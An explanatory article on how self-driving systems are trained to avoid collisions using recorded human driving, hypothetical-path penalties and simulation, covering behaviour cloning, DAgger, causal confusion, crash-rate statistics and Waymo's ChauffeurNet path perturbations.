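# How self-driving systems learn to avoid crashes from recorded driving and simulation

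## Why driving systems are not trained by crashing

A self-driving system uses sensors and software to steer a car and control its speed in place of a human driver. Early systems followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Developers now train more and more of the software with machine learning. They adjust the numbers inside a neural network step by step until its output on a large set of examples is close to what they want.

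Above all, a driving system must not hit anything, which is hard to teach by trial and error. Reinforcement learning, the obvious method, depends on mistakes. The system acts, and training then adjusts it towards the actions that earned a higher reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. A program that learns a video game this way loses thousands of times before it plays well, which harms no one, but a car that learned about pedestrians this way on a real street would have to hit some of them.

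Developers teach driving systems to avoid collisions almost entirely without crashing real cars. They use recordings of people driving without crashing, calculations about paths that no car took, and simulators, where collisions cause no physical damage.

### The parts of a driving system

A self-driving system has several parts. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a parked van, a cyclist and a red light ahead. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The driving policy is the learned function that turns what the car observes into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed. Avoiding a pedestrian depends on all of these parts, because even a perfect policy can hit someone whom perception failed to detect.

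The risk of crashing during training comes mostly from the policy, because only its output moves the car. Perception and prediction can be trained without putting anyone in danger. Perception can learn from labelled pictures, and prediction can learn from any recording of traffic, since the same recording shows where each pedestrian went next.

In a modular system, developers build these parts separately and pass the results from one to the next. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that this design is easier to interpret and engineer, but that errors accumulate from one module to the next. An end-to-end system uses a single network that runs from sensor data to driving action, so training on a driving mistake can also correct the perception that led to it. Many recent designs keep recognisable perception and prediction stages inside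 that network. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, lists interpretability and causal confusion among the challenges of the approach. In causal confusion, a network bases its action on something that merely accompanies the real reason for it.

A driving system's design affects how easily developers can train it without crashes. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a policy from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, whose input is a picture of the scene from above, with every car and pedestrian drawn as a box, rather than camera images. A developer can create a dangerous situation by moving a box. For an end-to-end network, the developer must also produce the camera image that would have resulted. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Chitta, Packer and colleagues from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives this demanding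 rendering as one reason why training a system on the consequences of its actions has become much more complex.

### Open loop and closed loop

The more exact term for "with consequences" is "closed loop," which means that the policy's actions determine the next situation it faces, as on a real road. In open loop, a developer compares the policy's output with a recording, and the policy's actions don't affect what happens next.

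Suppose a policy steers a car half a degree to the left of its intended course at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). The car drifts sideways by about 12 centimetres every second. This error barely shows in an open-loop test, because each new frame starts again from the human driver's position. In closed loop the drift adds up, and after ten seconds without a correction the car is 1.2 metres off its line and probably over the lane marking. The view from there is one that rarely appears in recordings of careful human drivers. This difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets when it drives is called distribution shift.

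The standard way to train a policy is nevertheless open loop. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict what a recorded driver did in each situation, and Chitta and colleagues still call it the dominant approach. Good open-loop scores do not guarantee good driving. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, notes that open-loop and closed-loop scores rank planners differently on nuPlan, a benchmark made from recorded traffic. This matters particularly for collisions, because a crash usually follows a series of the car's own actions, and the policy never carries out such a series in open-loop training.

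### Safe exploration

Letting a system learn from its own driving on real roads raises the problem of safe exploration, which also arises in reinforcement learning outside driving. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal given current information but help the system learn about its environment. Such actions can at worst lose points in an Atari game, but their consequences in the real world can be much worse.

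A common way for a learning system to explore is to usually take the action that currently looks best, but take a random action with some small probability. If that probability is 1 percent, a car that chooses an action ten times a second will act randomly every ten seconds on average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that such randomness can cause many catastrophic failures while the system learns, and more afterwards if the randomness remains.

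Exploration can be made safer. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic, a second network that estimates how unsafe a state is and tends to overestimate the danger. They prove an upper limit on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every round of training, and in their experiments their method had far fewer failures during training than earlier methods. That is real progress for a robot arm in a laboratory, but even a reduced rate of catastrophic failures is unacceptable for a car among pedestrians. A system with no information about a danger has no reason to avoid it the first time, so methods without outside knowledge cannot bring the rate to zero, as *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* concludes.

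*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents what it calls a fundamental negative result for the field. Roughly, a learner designed to end up acting optimally in any environment must try so many things that it eventually destroys or disables itself in a dangerous one. The paper also lists ways to relax the requirement of optimal behavior. A learner can copy an expert, ask for help, stay within bounds or explore in simulation. Self-driving developers rely mainly on copying and simulation, both of which give the learner knowledge from outside sources.

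*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Waabi, gives three objections specific to training on roads. It is dangerous to change a car's software while it is driving without verifying each new version. Learning to handle critical situations means putting the car into them, which the researchers consider unethical when other people are on the road. Rare situations can also take an extremely long time to occur.

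### A collision without an impact

To avoid collisions, a driving system must learn what a collision is and which actions lead to one. It could learn both from a real crash, but developers can teach it both without one.

What counts as a collision is a matter of geometry. Seen from above, a car is a rectangle and a pedestrian is a small box, and if the two overlap at the same moment, they have collided. A computer can check this in a fraction of a millisecond for positions that no real car ever occupied. ChauffeurNet uses a graded version of the check. For each future moment the network outputs a map B(x, y), the probability that the car's body will cover each pixel of the view from above. A second map, Obj(x, y), is 1 wherever another road user is and 0 everywhere else. The collision loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, multiplies the maps and averages over all pixels:

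L = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the picture, here 400 pixels each, at 20 centimetres to the pixel. If a pedestrian covers nine pixels and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.8, the sum is 7.2 and the loss is 7.2 divided by 160,000, or 0.000045. The number is tiny, but a developer can multiply it by any weight. The loss is useful for training because it changes smoothly as the planned path moves, so the training procedure can work out which way to shift the path to reduce the overlap.

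Developers can use ordinary mechanics to work out which actions would make the car overlap with another road user. They calculate where the car will be half a second or two seconds later from its speed, steering and braking force. The positions of other road users come from a recording or a simulator.

The designer then decides how heavily to penalize a collision, and a reward of minus one is a common choice. The penalty must be large enough, relative to the reward for making progress, that the system never gains by hitting someone, but it doesn't have to reflect repair or medical costs. The physics of the impact, including damage and injuries, is mostly left out, because ordinary avoidance requires knowing where contact would happen and little about its effects. Those effects matter when every available path hits something and the system has to choose the least harmful impact.

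### One scene, three training signals

Developers turn these ideas into three kinds of training signal: a recorded driver's action, a penalty computed on a hypothetical path, and a reward earned in simulation. An invented scene shows how they differ.

A car is travelling down a street at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead and freezes in the lane. The alert driver brakes after half a second, slowing the car at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The car covers 6.7 metres before braking begins and 12.8 metres while it slows, so it stops about 5.5 metres short of the pedestrian, and its sensors record the whole event.

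Behaviour cloning trains a policy by reducing the distance between its planned path and the path the recorded driver took. Two seconds after the pedestrian appeared, the human-driven car was 18.9 metres down the road. A policy that keeps its speed plans to be at 26.8 metres. Reducing this 7.9-metre gap pushes the policy towards braking, so it can learn to brake from a recording without a crash.

Pure imitation measures a policy's error by its distance from the human's path, which does not show how dangerous the policy is. For example, one policy might brake at once and another might wait 1.3 seconds. At the two-second mark, the early braker has stopped at 12.8 metres, 6.1 metres behind the human's position. The late braker is at 25 metres, 6.1 metres ahead of the human's position, and has just reached the pedestrian at about 19 mph. Pure imitation gives both policies the same error at that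 moment.

Developers can distinguish the early braker from the late one by penalizing collisions on hypothetical paths. They take the same recording, move the car's outline along each planned path and check whether it overlaps the pedestrian's recorded position. The early braker gets a penalty of zero and the late braker gets a large one. The calculation also works for paths that no human tried, such as steering around the pedestrian. According to *LaWanle*, most of the further training that end-to-end models receive after imitation still uses recorded situations and rules that score candidate paths. Some developers, including those of the driving models AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, use such scores as rewards and call this reinforcement fine-tuning, even though the policy's choice does not change the next recorded frame.

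The weakness of this method is that other road users keep doing what they did in the recording. Zhang and colleagues, who use such imagined paths to supplement their simulator, state openly that they assume other road users do not react to the car. If the policy plans a swerve into the opposite lane, an oncoming driver keeps coming at the recorded speed, because nobody swerved on the day. The calculation may then include a crash that a real driver would have prevented. It can also treat a path as safe when the car would have startled the pedestrian into stepping back into it. The calculation covers only the length of the planned path, which in ChauffeurNet is ten steps of 0.2 seconds each, so it misses an overlap that comes three seconds later.

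A reward earned in simulation covers the longer chain. The developer rebuilds the street in software, and the policy drives through it in closed loop. If it brakes too late, the outlines overlap, the simulator gives a reward of minus one and the run starts again. In the next run the pedestrian may step out at 20 metres, or may not step out at all. Reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, usually discounted by a factor γ for every time step in between:

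return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision penalty of −1 still counts as about −0.74 for the action the policy took three seconds earlier, before the pedestrian was in view. Over many runs, the policy can therefore learn to slow down beside parked vans, which a two-second check on the final approach would miss. This learning depends on the simulated pedestrian behaving roughly as real pedestrians do.

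### How rarely recorded driving contains a crash

Even if the danger were acceptable, learning from real crashes would be slow. ChauffeurNet learned from about 60 days of continuous driving, or 43,200 miles (60 × 24 × 30) at an assumed average of 30 mph. At a rounded rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, that distance would include an average of about 0.0004 fatal crashes.

Actual rates support much the same conclusion. The first two columns of figures below are taken or directly derived from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The overview reports the year's crashes over 3.29 trillion miles of driving. The other columns are calculated from these figures.

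| Type of crash | Crashes in 2024 | Per 100 million miles | Expected in 43,200 miles | Driving day and night at 30 mph until one is expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 1.10 | 0.0005 | 345 years |
| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 50.9 | 0.022 | 7.5 years |
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 187.6 | 0.08 | 2 years |

Sixty days of driving thus have about a one in twelve chance of including a police-reported crash, and nobody is hurt in nearly three quarters of those crashes. The scene with the parked van is far rarer. NHTSA counts 7,080 pedestrians killed and an estimated 71,635 injured in 2024, or one pedestrian killed or injured for every 42 million miles driven. A single car would need about 160 years of driving day and night to cover that distance.

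These national averages are too low because police reports miss many minor crashes. Including unreported crashes, the National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit organisation, estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, involving 23.3 million vehicles. Counting vehicles is arguably fairer here, because a recording car can be any of the vehicles in a collision. Using the vehicle count raises the expected number of crashes in the 60-day data set to about 0.3, most of them minor. The death rate, however, is falling. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.19 in 2024 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). They fell again to an estimated 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

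A driving system would also learn very little from one crash. Trial-and-error methods need many examples, and Zhang and colleagues mention policies that took several weeks to train in a simulator. If a policy needed 1,000 police-reported crashes, a modest number for such methods, one car would have to drive day and night for about 2,000 years.

Crashes are less scarce in a large fleet. A million customers' cars, each driven 30 miles a day, would have more than 50 police-reported crashes daily and a fatal one every three days. The rarity of crashes is therefore a strong argument against relying on them for a company with a few hundred test vehicles, but a much weaker one for a big manufacturer, which can and should study its crash records. But a crash record shows only what happened. To learn from it, a policy also needs to know what would have happened if, for example, the driver had braked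 half a second earlier, so even a large fleet still needs hypothetical paths or a simulator.

### What the substitutes may get wrong

Policies learn from substitutes for real crashes, and these substitutes can differ from the road. Recordings mostly show what competent drivers did in the situations they get into. Penalizing a hypothetical path treats other road users as if they could not respond. In a simulator they can respond, but the pedestrians, tyres and camera images are models that somebody wrote or trained. Xu and colleagues note that real data is expensive and contains few dangerous events, while virtual data can supply those events on demand but needs careful calibration to stay close to real behaviour. Developers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the resulting drop in a policy's performance between simulation and the road.

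The gap between simulation and real traffic may not show up in training. If every simulated pedestrian who steps out from behind a van keeps walking at a steady pace, a policy can reach a collision rate of zero by passing just behind them. A real pedestrian may see the car and turn back into its path.

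## Learning by copying recorded drivers

Developers usually start with recordings because the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in them are real, so nobody has to model how a person behind a parked van will move. But many of the failures in behaviour cloning happen because recordings show almost nothing of the situations their drivers avoided.

### Where the recordings come from

A self-driving company can record its own test fleet, in which trained drivers steer cars that carry the full set of sensors. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 5.6 million miles that Waymo's safety drivers had driven by hand, and excluded all miles driven by software to keep data quality high. At the American average rate, 5.6 million miles of driving would include only about ten police-reported crashes.

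A manufacturer can also collect driving from its customers' cars. The fleet of a million cars in the earlier example would cover 5.6 million miles in under five hours. Storing all that video is impractical, so the manufacturer must choose which clips to upload. Customers also drive less carefully than paid test drivers, and a cloned policy can learn their speeding and rolling stops. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of video-generating models, used footage from NATIX, a company that gathers it from private cars. NATIX is releasing the footage to the public in stages.

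Researchers without a fleet rely on public data sets. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) compares 30 existing driving data sets and adds a new one assembled from dashcam videos on YouTube. The new set excludes crashes because the clips people share online show far more collisions and near misses than ordinary driving does. Developers cannot clone a driver directly from such video, since it doesn't record the steering and pedals.

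The largest collections with full sensor data belong to companies. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the research group KE:SAI puts the training data of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 model at 80,000 hours and guesses that NVIDIA selected them from more than a million. Two studies of how performance changes with the amount of data also used company recordings. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked with the Chinese car maker Li Auto on *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, and Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* at NVIDIA.

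| Recordings | Hours | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo safety drivers | 447,000 | Baniodeh and colleagues |
| Alpamayo 1 training data | 80,000 | KE:SAI |
| CROWD, dashcam video from YouTube | 36,204 | Alam and colleagues |
| ONE-Drive, Li Auto | about 30,000 | Zheng and colleagues |
| NVIDIA internal data for the scaling study | 8,192 | Naumann and colleagues |
| NATIX footage from 28 countries | about 5,500 | *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* |
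| NVIDIA Physical AI AV, public | 1,727 | Alam and colleagues |
| nuPlan, public | 1,200 | Alam and colleagues |
| nuScenes, public | 5.6 | Alam and colleagues |

Most of these hours are uneventful. In Naumann and colleagues' data, lane keeping makes up 91.8 percent, turns 5.2 percent and lane changes 3 percent, so 8,192 hours contain only about 250 hours of lane changes. Developers therefore filter and rebalance the data before training. For the world model *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), NVIDIA used 3 million 20-second clips selected to balance city and country roads, day and night, and slow and fast driving. Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 30-second stretches from nearly 6 million drives and removed invalid and duplicate material. They then cut each stretch into about nine overlapping examples, each with 5 seconds of past and 11 seconds of future. Because neighbouring examples share most of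 their seconds, the resulting 541 million examples are much less varied than the same number of separate recordings would be.

Selection can discard most of the available data. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, started with about 10,000 labelled clips from NVIDIA's public data. Over four rounds, it picked clips that covered missing scenarios or resembled earlier failures, and it kept 1,400, or less than eight hours of driving.

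Developers also have to keep test data separate from training data, because a network can memorise a junction and then score well on another recording of it. Naumann and colleagues prevented this by grouping drives that shared any territory and assigning each whole group to either training or testing.

### One training step

In behaviour cloning, the developer searches for network weights θ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

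maximise Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is what the car observed at moment t, aₜ is what the recorded driver did, and π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives that action. The sum runs over all recorded moments. The logarithm makes the penalty severe when the policy gives the driver's action a probability near zero.

The recording of the driver who braked for a pedestrian beside a parked van can illustrate one training step. For simplicity, the policy in this example has only three possible actions.

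1. The training software draws a batch of recorded moments at random. Baniodeh and colleagues used 512 at a time. The moment with the pedestrian is one of them.
2. The network processes the observation and outputs a probability for each action: 0.7 for keeping speed, 0.2 for braking gently and 0.1 for braking hard.
3. The recorded driver braked hard, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. With a probability of 0.9 for hard braking it would have been only 0.11.
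4. The software works out how the loss would change with each of the network's weights. For the raw scores behind the three probabilities, the answer is simple: 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, which is each probability minus 1 for the recorded action and minus 0 for the others.
5. The software moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If this shifted the raw scores by half of those amounts, the probabilities would become 0.59, 0.22 and 0.19, and the loss would fall to 1.67.

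A real training step is much smaller, because the same weights also have to fit the other examples in the batch. Nothing in the calculation identifies the pedestrian as the reason for braking, so the network can only learn to link braking to whatever tends to be present in the input when drivers brake.

If the policy outputs a single path instead of probabilities for separate actions, the usual loss is the squared distance from the recorded path. This is the same objective if we assume that recorded paths scatter around the planned one in a bell curve of fixed width. That assumption fails at a fork. If half of the recorded drivers went left and half went right, the path with the smallest average error runs down the middle, where nobody drove. Baniodeh and colleagues avoid this by dividing motion into a fixed set of small displacements and predicting a probability for each. KE:SAI uses a diffusion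 model, which turns random noise into a path step by step and can produce a path that follows one branch.

### What more data buys

The Waymo study is the largest of the three scaling studies. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks, each with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable weights, to predict the movements of eight road users at once. The prediction loss followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing reduced it by about the same factor. The best way to use ten times the computing was to make the network about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best network was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which helps because it has to run on a computer in the car.

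The improvement slowed slightly at the high end. The researchers could not tell whether this was because they were nearing the limit of how well traffic can be predicted or because their examples overlapped and their inputs were simplified.

In open loop, the other studies found similar curves. Zheng and colleagues found that the average distance from the recorded path shrank with the amount of data to the power −0.188, so doubling the data cuts the error by about 12 percent. Naumann and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much more data further improvements would require. Starting from 8,192 hours, a 1 percent improvement in the predicted position three seconds ahead would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent improvement 29,000 and a 5 percent improvement 273,000. These figures may be too low, because an earlier fit on smaller data sets had predicted that 4,793 hours would be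 enough for a result that actually took 8,192. A larger image network helped more than extra recordings did, matching the smaller network's best result with only about 3,000 hours.

Findings on closed-loop driving conflict across the studies. Baniodeh and colleagues had their networks drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among road users whose movements were partly replayed from logs and partly reactive. The number of failed runs fell steadily as training increased. Failures included both collisions and runs in which the car travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had, so the total does not show how quickly collisions alone declined.

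Naumann and colleagues tested their policies on two simulated highway scenes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The distance driven before the car left the road grew until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. In the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, the safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Changing the mix of demonstrations helped more than adding to them. Doubling the share of two rare and badly handled manoeuvres, with the total amount of data unchanged, reduced the path error on those manoeuvres by roughly 10 to 17 percent.

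Many earlier comparisons had mixed designs, and Baniodeh and colleagues attribute their better result to changing only the scale of one simple design. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the NVIDIA team did the same. Waymo had over 50 times as much data. Its networks also received a list of positions and lane markings rather than camera images, so unrealistic simulated images could not affect their driving. Either difference could matter, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

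Waymo's test cars also record the drivers around them, which adds training data at little extra cost. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks on those other road users alone. The networks needed ten miles of this observed driving to predict the test car's own path as accurately as networks trained on two to three miles of the test car's driving. Video from other sources would probably be less useful per mile, because in this study the same sensors on the same cars recorded both kinds of driving.

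### Why small errors grow

Because of distribution shift, a plateau like the one in NVIDIA's highway test is what theory would lead one to expect.

Suppose a policy's action differs from the expert's with probability e in situations that the expert reaches, and a drive lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as eT². The policy has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability e, and after that mistake every remaining step may go wrong too.

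With e = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten actions a second, the ceiling on the expected number of mistakes, eT², is 10. If each mistake stayed isolated, the expected number would be eT, or 0.1. The policy has a 9.5 percent chance of making a first mistake within the hundred steps. If it then got every later action wrong, it would average just under five wrong actions per drive. The growth with time matters more than these figures. Doubling the length of the drive raises the ceiling from 10 to 40, while the expected number of isolated mistakes rises only from 0.1 to 0.2.

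Real cloned policies often do better than this, because human drivers also make small deviations and the recordings contain some corrections. But the problem remains. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes tests of a model built on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on real roads. Before any closed-loop training, sideways failures were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as front collisions. Drift may have contributed to this, but so may the model's inability to turn at intersections.

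Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert drives first, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings. Then the policy drives, and the expert marks the right action for each situation it reached. The developer adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own errors lead to.

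If a policy has error rate e in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T, and it requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. It also requires the loss to be strongly convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and a neural network's loss surface does not have this shape. The error rate e may also be higher than before, because the expert's actions can be harder to predict in the odd situations that a half-trained policy gets into.

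The factor u is small when a policy drifts towards the lane marking, because an expert can undo the drift within a second or two. It can be large when the policy brakes late. In the scene with the parked van, a policy that keeps its speed for more than 0.9 seconds leaves even an expert with instant reactions too little room to stop. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for plain cloning.

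DAgger is also awkward on real roads, because the policy has to drive badly to reach the situations that need labels. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that a developer may be unable to put a human driver into the dangerous scenarios a learner encounters halfway through training. Labelling is hard too, because a person who is not controlling the car must give the exact steering angle for each moment without feeling how the car responds.

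Ahn, Kim and Park (2022), in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, got around the labelling problem with a real car in parking lots. Their expert clicked the point in the camera image where the car should head, and a standard controller calculated the steering and speed. They assumed stationary obstacles and no intersections, unlike city traffic. In a simulator, a program can act as the expert and crashes do no harm. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a version of DAgger in simulation overtook behaviour cloning after 10 million steps of experience.

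### Early ways to teach recovery

Developers had easier ways to teach recovery long before DAgger. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described in 1989, was a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. Its first version learned from computer-drawn roads. Pomerleau later trained it on a human driver's steering and shifted each camera image sideways to show the road as it would look from a van that had drifted. He paired each shifted image with the steering that would bring the van back.

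NVIDIA used side cameras for the same purpose in 2016. The data-collection car in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) had a camera on each side as well as one in the middle. An image from the left camera looks much like the view from a car that has drifted left, even though the human driver stayed in the centre of the lane. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), about the same system, describes how the developers changed the steering target for these images to one that leads back to the lane centre.

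Both methods cover small errors of position and angle. A side camera cannot show what the driver would have seen after braking a second too late, because the car would have been further down the road and a pedestrian might have reacted. Waymo's ChauffeurNet later altered whole recorded paths.

### Shortcuts

A policy can also fail in a familiar situation if it has learned to rely on the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues illustrate this with a camera inside a car that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but when it drives, it will brake only if the light is already on. If the same network is trained with the dashboard covered, it has to learn to brake for things on the road, such as pedestrians, and it drives better despite having less information.

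"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games in which some policies could also observe the previous action. In Pong, it appeared as a small symbol on the picture. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings more accurately but scored lower when they played.

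For driving, de Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

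The collision counts vary too much to prove much by themselves, but all three driving measures support the same conclusion, which is the opposite of what the prediction score suggests.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for this form of causal confusion, in which the misleading cue is the previous action. A policy can learn to copy that action because doing so usually matches the recorded driver. If a driver brakes once a minute and a camera records ten frames a second, a policy that repeats the previous frame's action is wrong in only two of 600 frames, one when braking starts and one when it ends. That policy is 99.7 percent accurate on the recording, but it would never start to brake when driving by itself.

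As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network with random parts of its input hidden, so that it works with any subset of cues. The developer then finds the right subset, either by asking an expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions or by letting each version drive and comparing the rewards. This took far fewer questions to the expert than DAgger, but it still requires an available expert or a safe place to drive. Some developers instead withhold the misleading input. Naumann and colleagues gave their network no past frames for this reason, though it still received the car's current speed and acceleration.

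Shortcuts are hard to detect from the outside. In *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, a July 2026 Reuters report in Claims Journal, Nissan's technology chief calls the end-to-end system of Wayve, a London company, "difficult to peer into". Waymo considers end-to-end models insufficient to guarantee safety at scale, so it uses them alongside hand-written rules and maps.

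### What current recipes do

The recipe that KE:SAI published in November 2026 deals with shortcuts mainly through the order of training. Its policy receives two front-camera images taken one second apart, the car's speed, and up to three target points on the planned route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. The speed input can lead to copycat behaviour, because in ordinary traffic a car's next speed is nearly always close to its present one. A policy that relies on this brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The target points can lead the policy to steer straight at them, even when one lies off the road.

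The group therefore adds these inputs late. In the first stage, the network learns only to recognise its surroundings. In the second, it learns to plan using the speed but not the target points, so at a fork it has to find a drivable branch from the images. The third stage adds the target points, while the part that recognises the surroundings stays fixed. The software still hides each point with a probability of 91 percent, so all three are missing in about 75 percent of the examples (0.91³) and the policy cannot learn to depend on them.

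KE:SAI trained this policy on about 1,800 hours of public data in less than a day, on one machine with eight processors. In KE:SAI's own tests in the AlpaSim simulator, the policy beat Alpamayo 1, which was trained on 80,000 hours. This is good evidence that the training method can matter more than the number of hours, at least on current benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about road safety, because the two models differ in many other ways and neither result comes from real traffic.

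The policy needs the second camera image because a single image cannot show whether the car ahead is slowing down. The experiments of de Haan and colleagues show that a cloned policy may misuse this history and drive worse, and the order of training is one way to make that less likely.

The expert being copied can also cause a shortcut. Many researchers train policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, by copying a program that is given the exact position and speed of everything in the simulated town. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an expert can be unsuitable to copy. It brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the learner behind a van, so the learner receives an example of braking with no visible cause. It also passes other cars with very little room because it has their exact speeds, which is unsafe for a learner that must estimate those speeds from sensors. The learner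 also receives only a single target point for the route, while the expert has the whole path.

Researchers limited the expert driver that the learner copies to information the learner's sensors could provide. The new expert ignores hidden road users, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns. It drove no better than the old one, but the same learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 when it copied this expert on a benchmark with routes of about two kilometres. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. On another benchmark, with routes of about 150 metres, the learner's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Route length probably explains part of the difference, since errors have more room to accumulate on a long route.

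Nguyen and colleagues then changed how the network used its target points and gave it three instead of one, which raised the long-route score to 42.1. Infractions generally fell, but the car strayed from its route more often because it no longer steered straight at the target. That shortcut was a flaw, but it had also pulled the car back after it drifted.

Human drivers can also notice more than the policy does, because they turn their heads, hear sirens and make eye contact with pedestrians. When a driver brakes for a cyclist approaching from the side, a policy with only a front camera is trained on an example of braking for no visible reason. Developers cannot restrict what a human driver notices, as they can with a program, but they can give the policy a wider view. When Naumann and colleagues added left and right cameras to their 512-hour training set, lane keeping stayed the same, while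 the error on turns and lane changes fell by 4 to 5 percent.

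## Adding artificial mistakes to recorded driving

Side cameras show a network the view from a car that has drifted slightly. Waymo's ChauffeurNet (2018) went further and altered recorded paths so that some led to collisions with other road users. It is the clearest early case of a policy learning to avoid collisions from recordings that contained none.

Bansal and colleagues give the size of their 60-day data set as 30 million examples in their introduction and about 26 million in their description of the data. The lower figure matches 60 days of driving sampled every 0.2 seconds. They removed long stops, and they also removed all highway driving because the network's view reached only 64 metres ahead.

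Plain behaviour cloning on this data produced a policy that followed lanes and stopped for stop signs and red lights. On a narrow street, however, it often hit a parked car or got stuck behind it, even when there was room to pass. Careful drivers rarely have to recover from a bad approach. *Learning to Drive* (2018), Waymo's own account of the project, says the company did not want expert drivers to get into near-collisions or climb kerbs just to show a network how to recover. The developers created examples of recovery on a computer instead.

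### Bending a recorded path

ChauffeurNet's top-down pictures show the road map, traffic lights, speed limits and planned route. They also show the car's outline, its positions over the past eight seconds and boxes marking other road users over the past second. The network outputs a planned path, and a separate controller turns it into steering, acceleration and braking.

The software makes an artificial mistake in four steps:

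1. It takes a recorded path and fixes the start and end points.
2. It moves the point in the middle, the car's present position, by a random distance of up to 0.5 metres lengthways and up to 0.5 metres sideways. It also turns the car by up to 60 degrees.
3. It fits a smooth curve through the three points. The second half of the curve leads from the wrong position back to the driver's own path, and the network learns to predict this half.
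4. It discards curves that bend too sharply to be practical.

Some of the remaining paths hit other road users or leave the road, and Bansal and colleagues kept them on purpose. If the driver passed 40 centimetres from a parked car, shifting the moving car 50 centimetres towards it makes the two overlap by 10 centimetres. Turning the car can have a larger effect. When a car 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide turns 20 degrees about its centre, its front corner reaches almost 0.8 metres further to the side.

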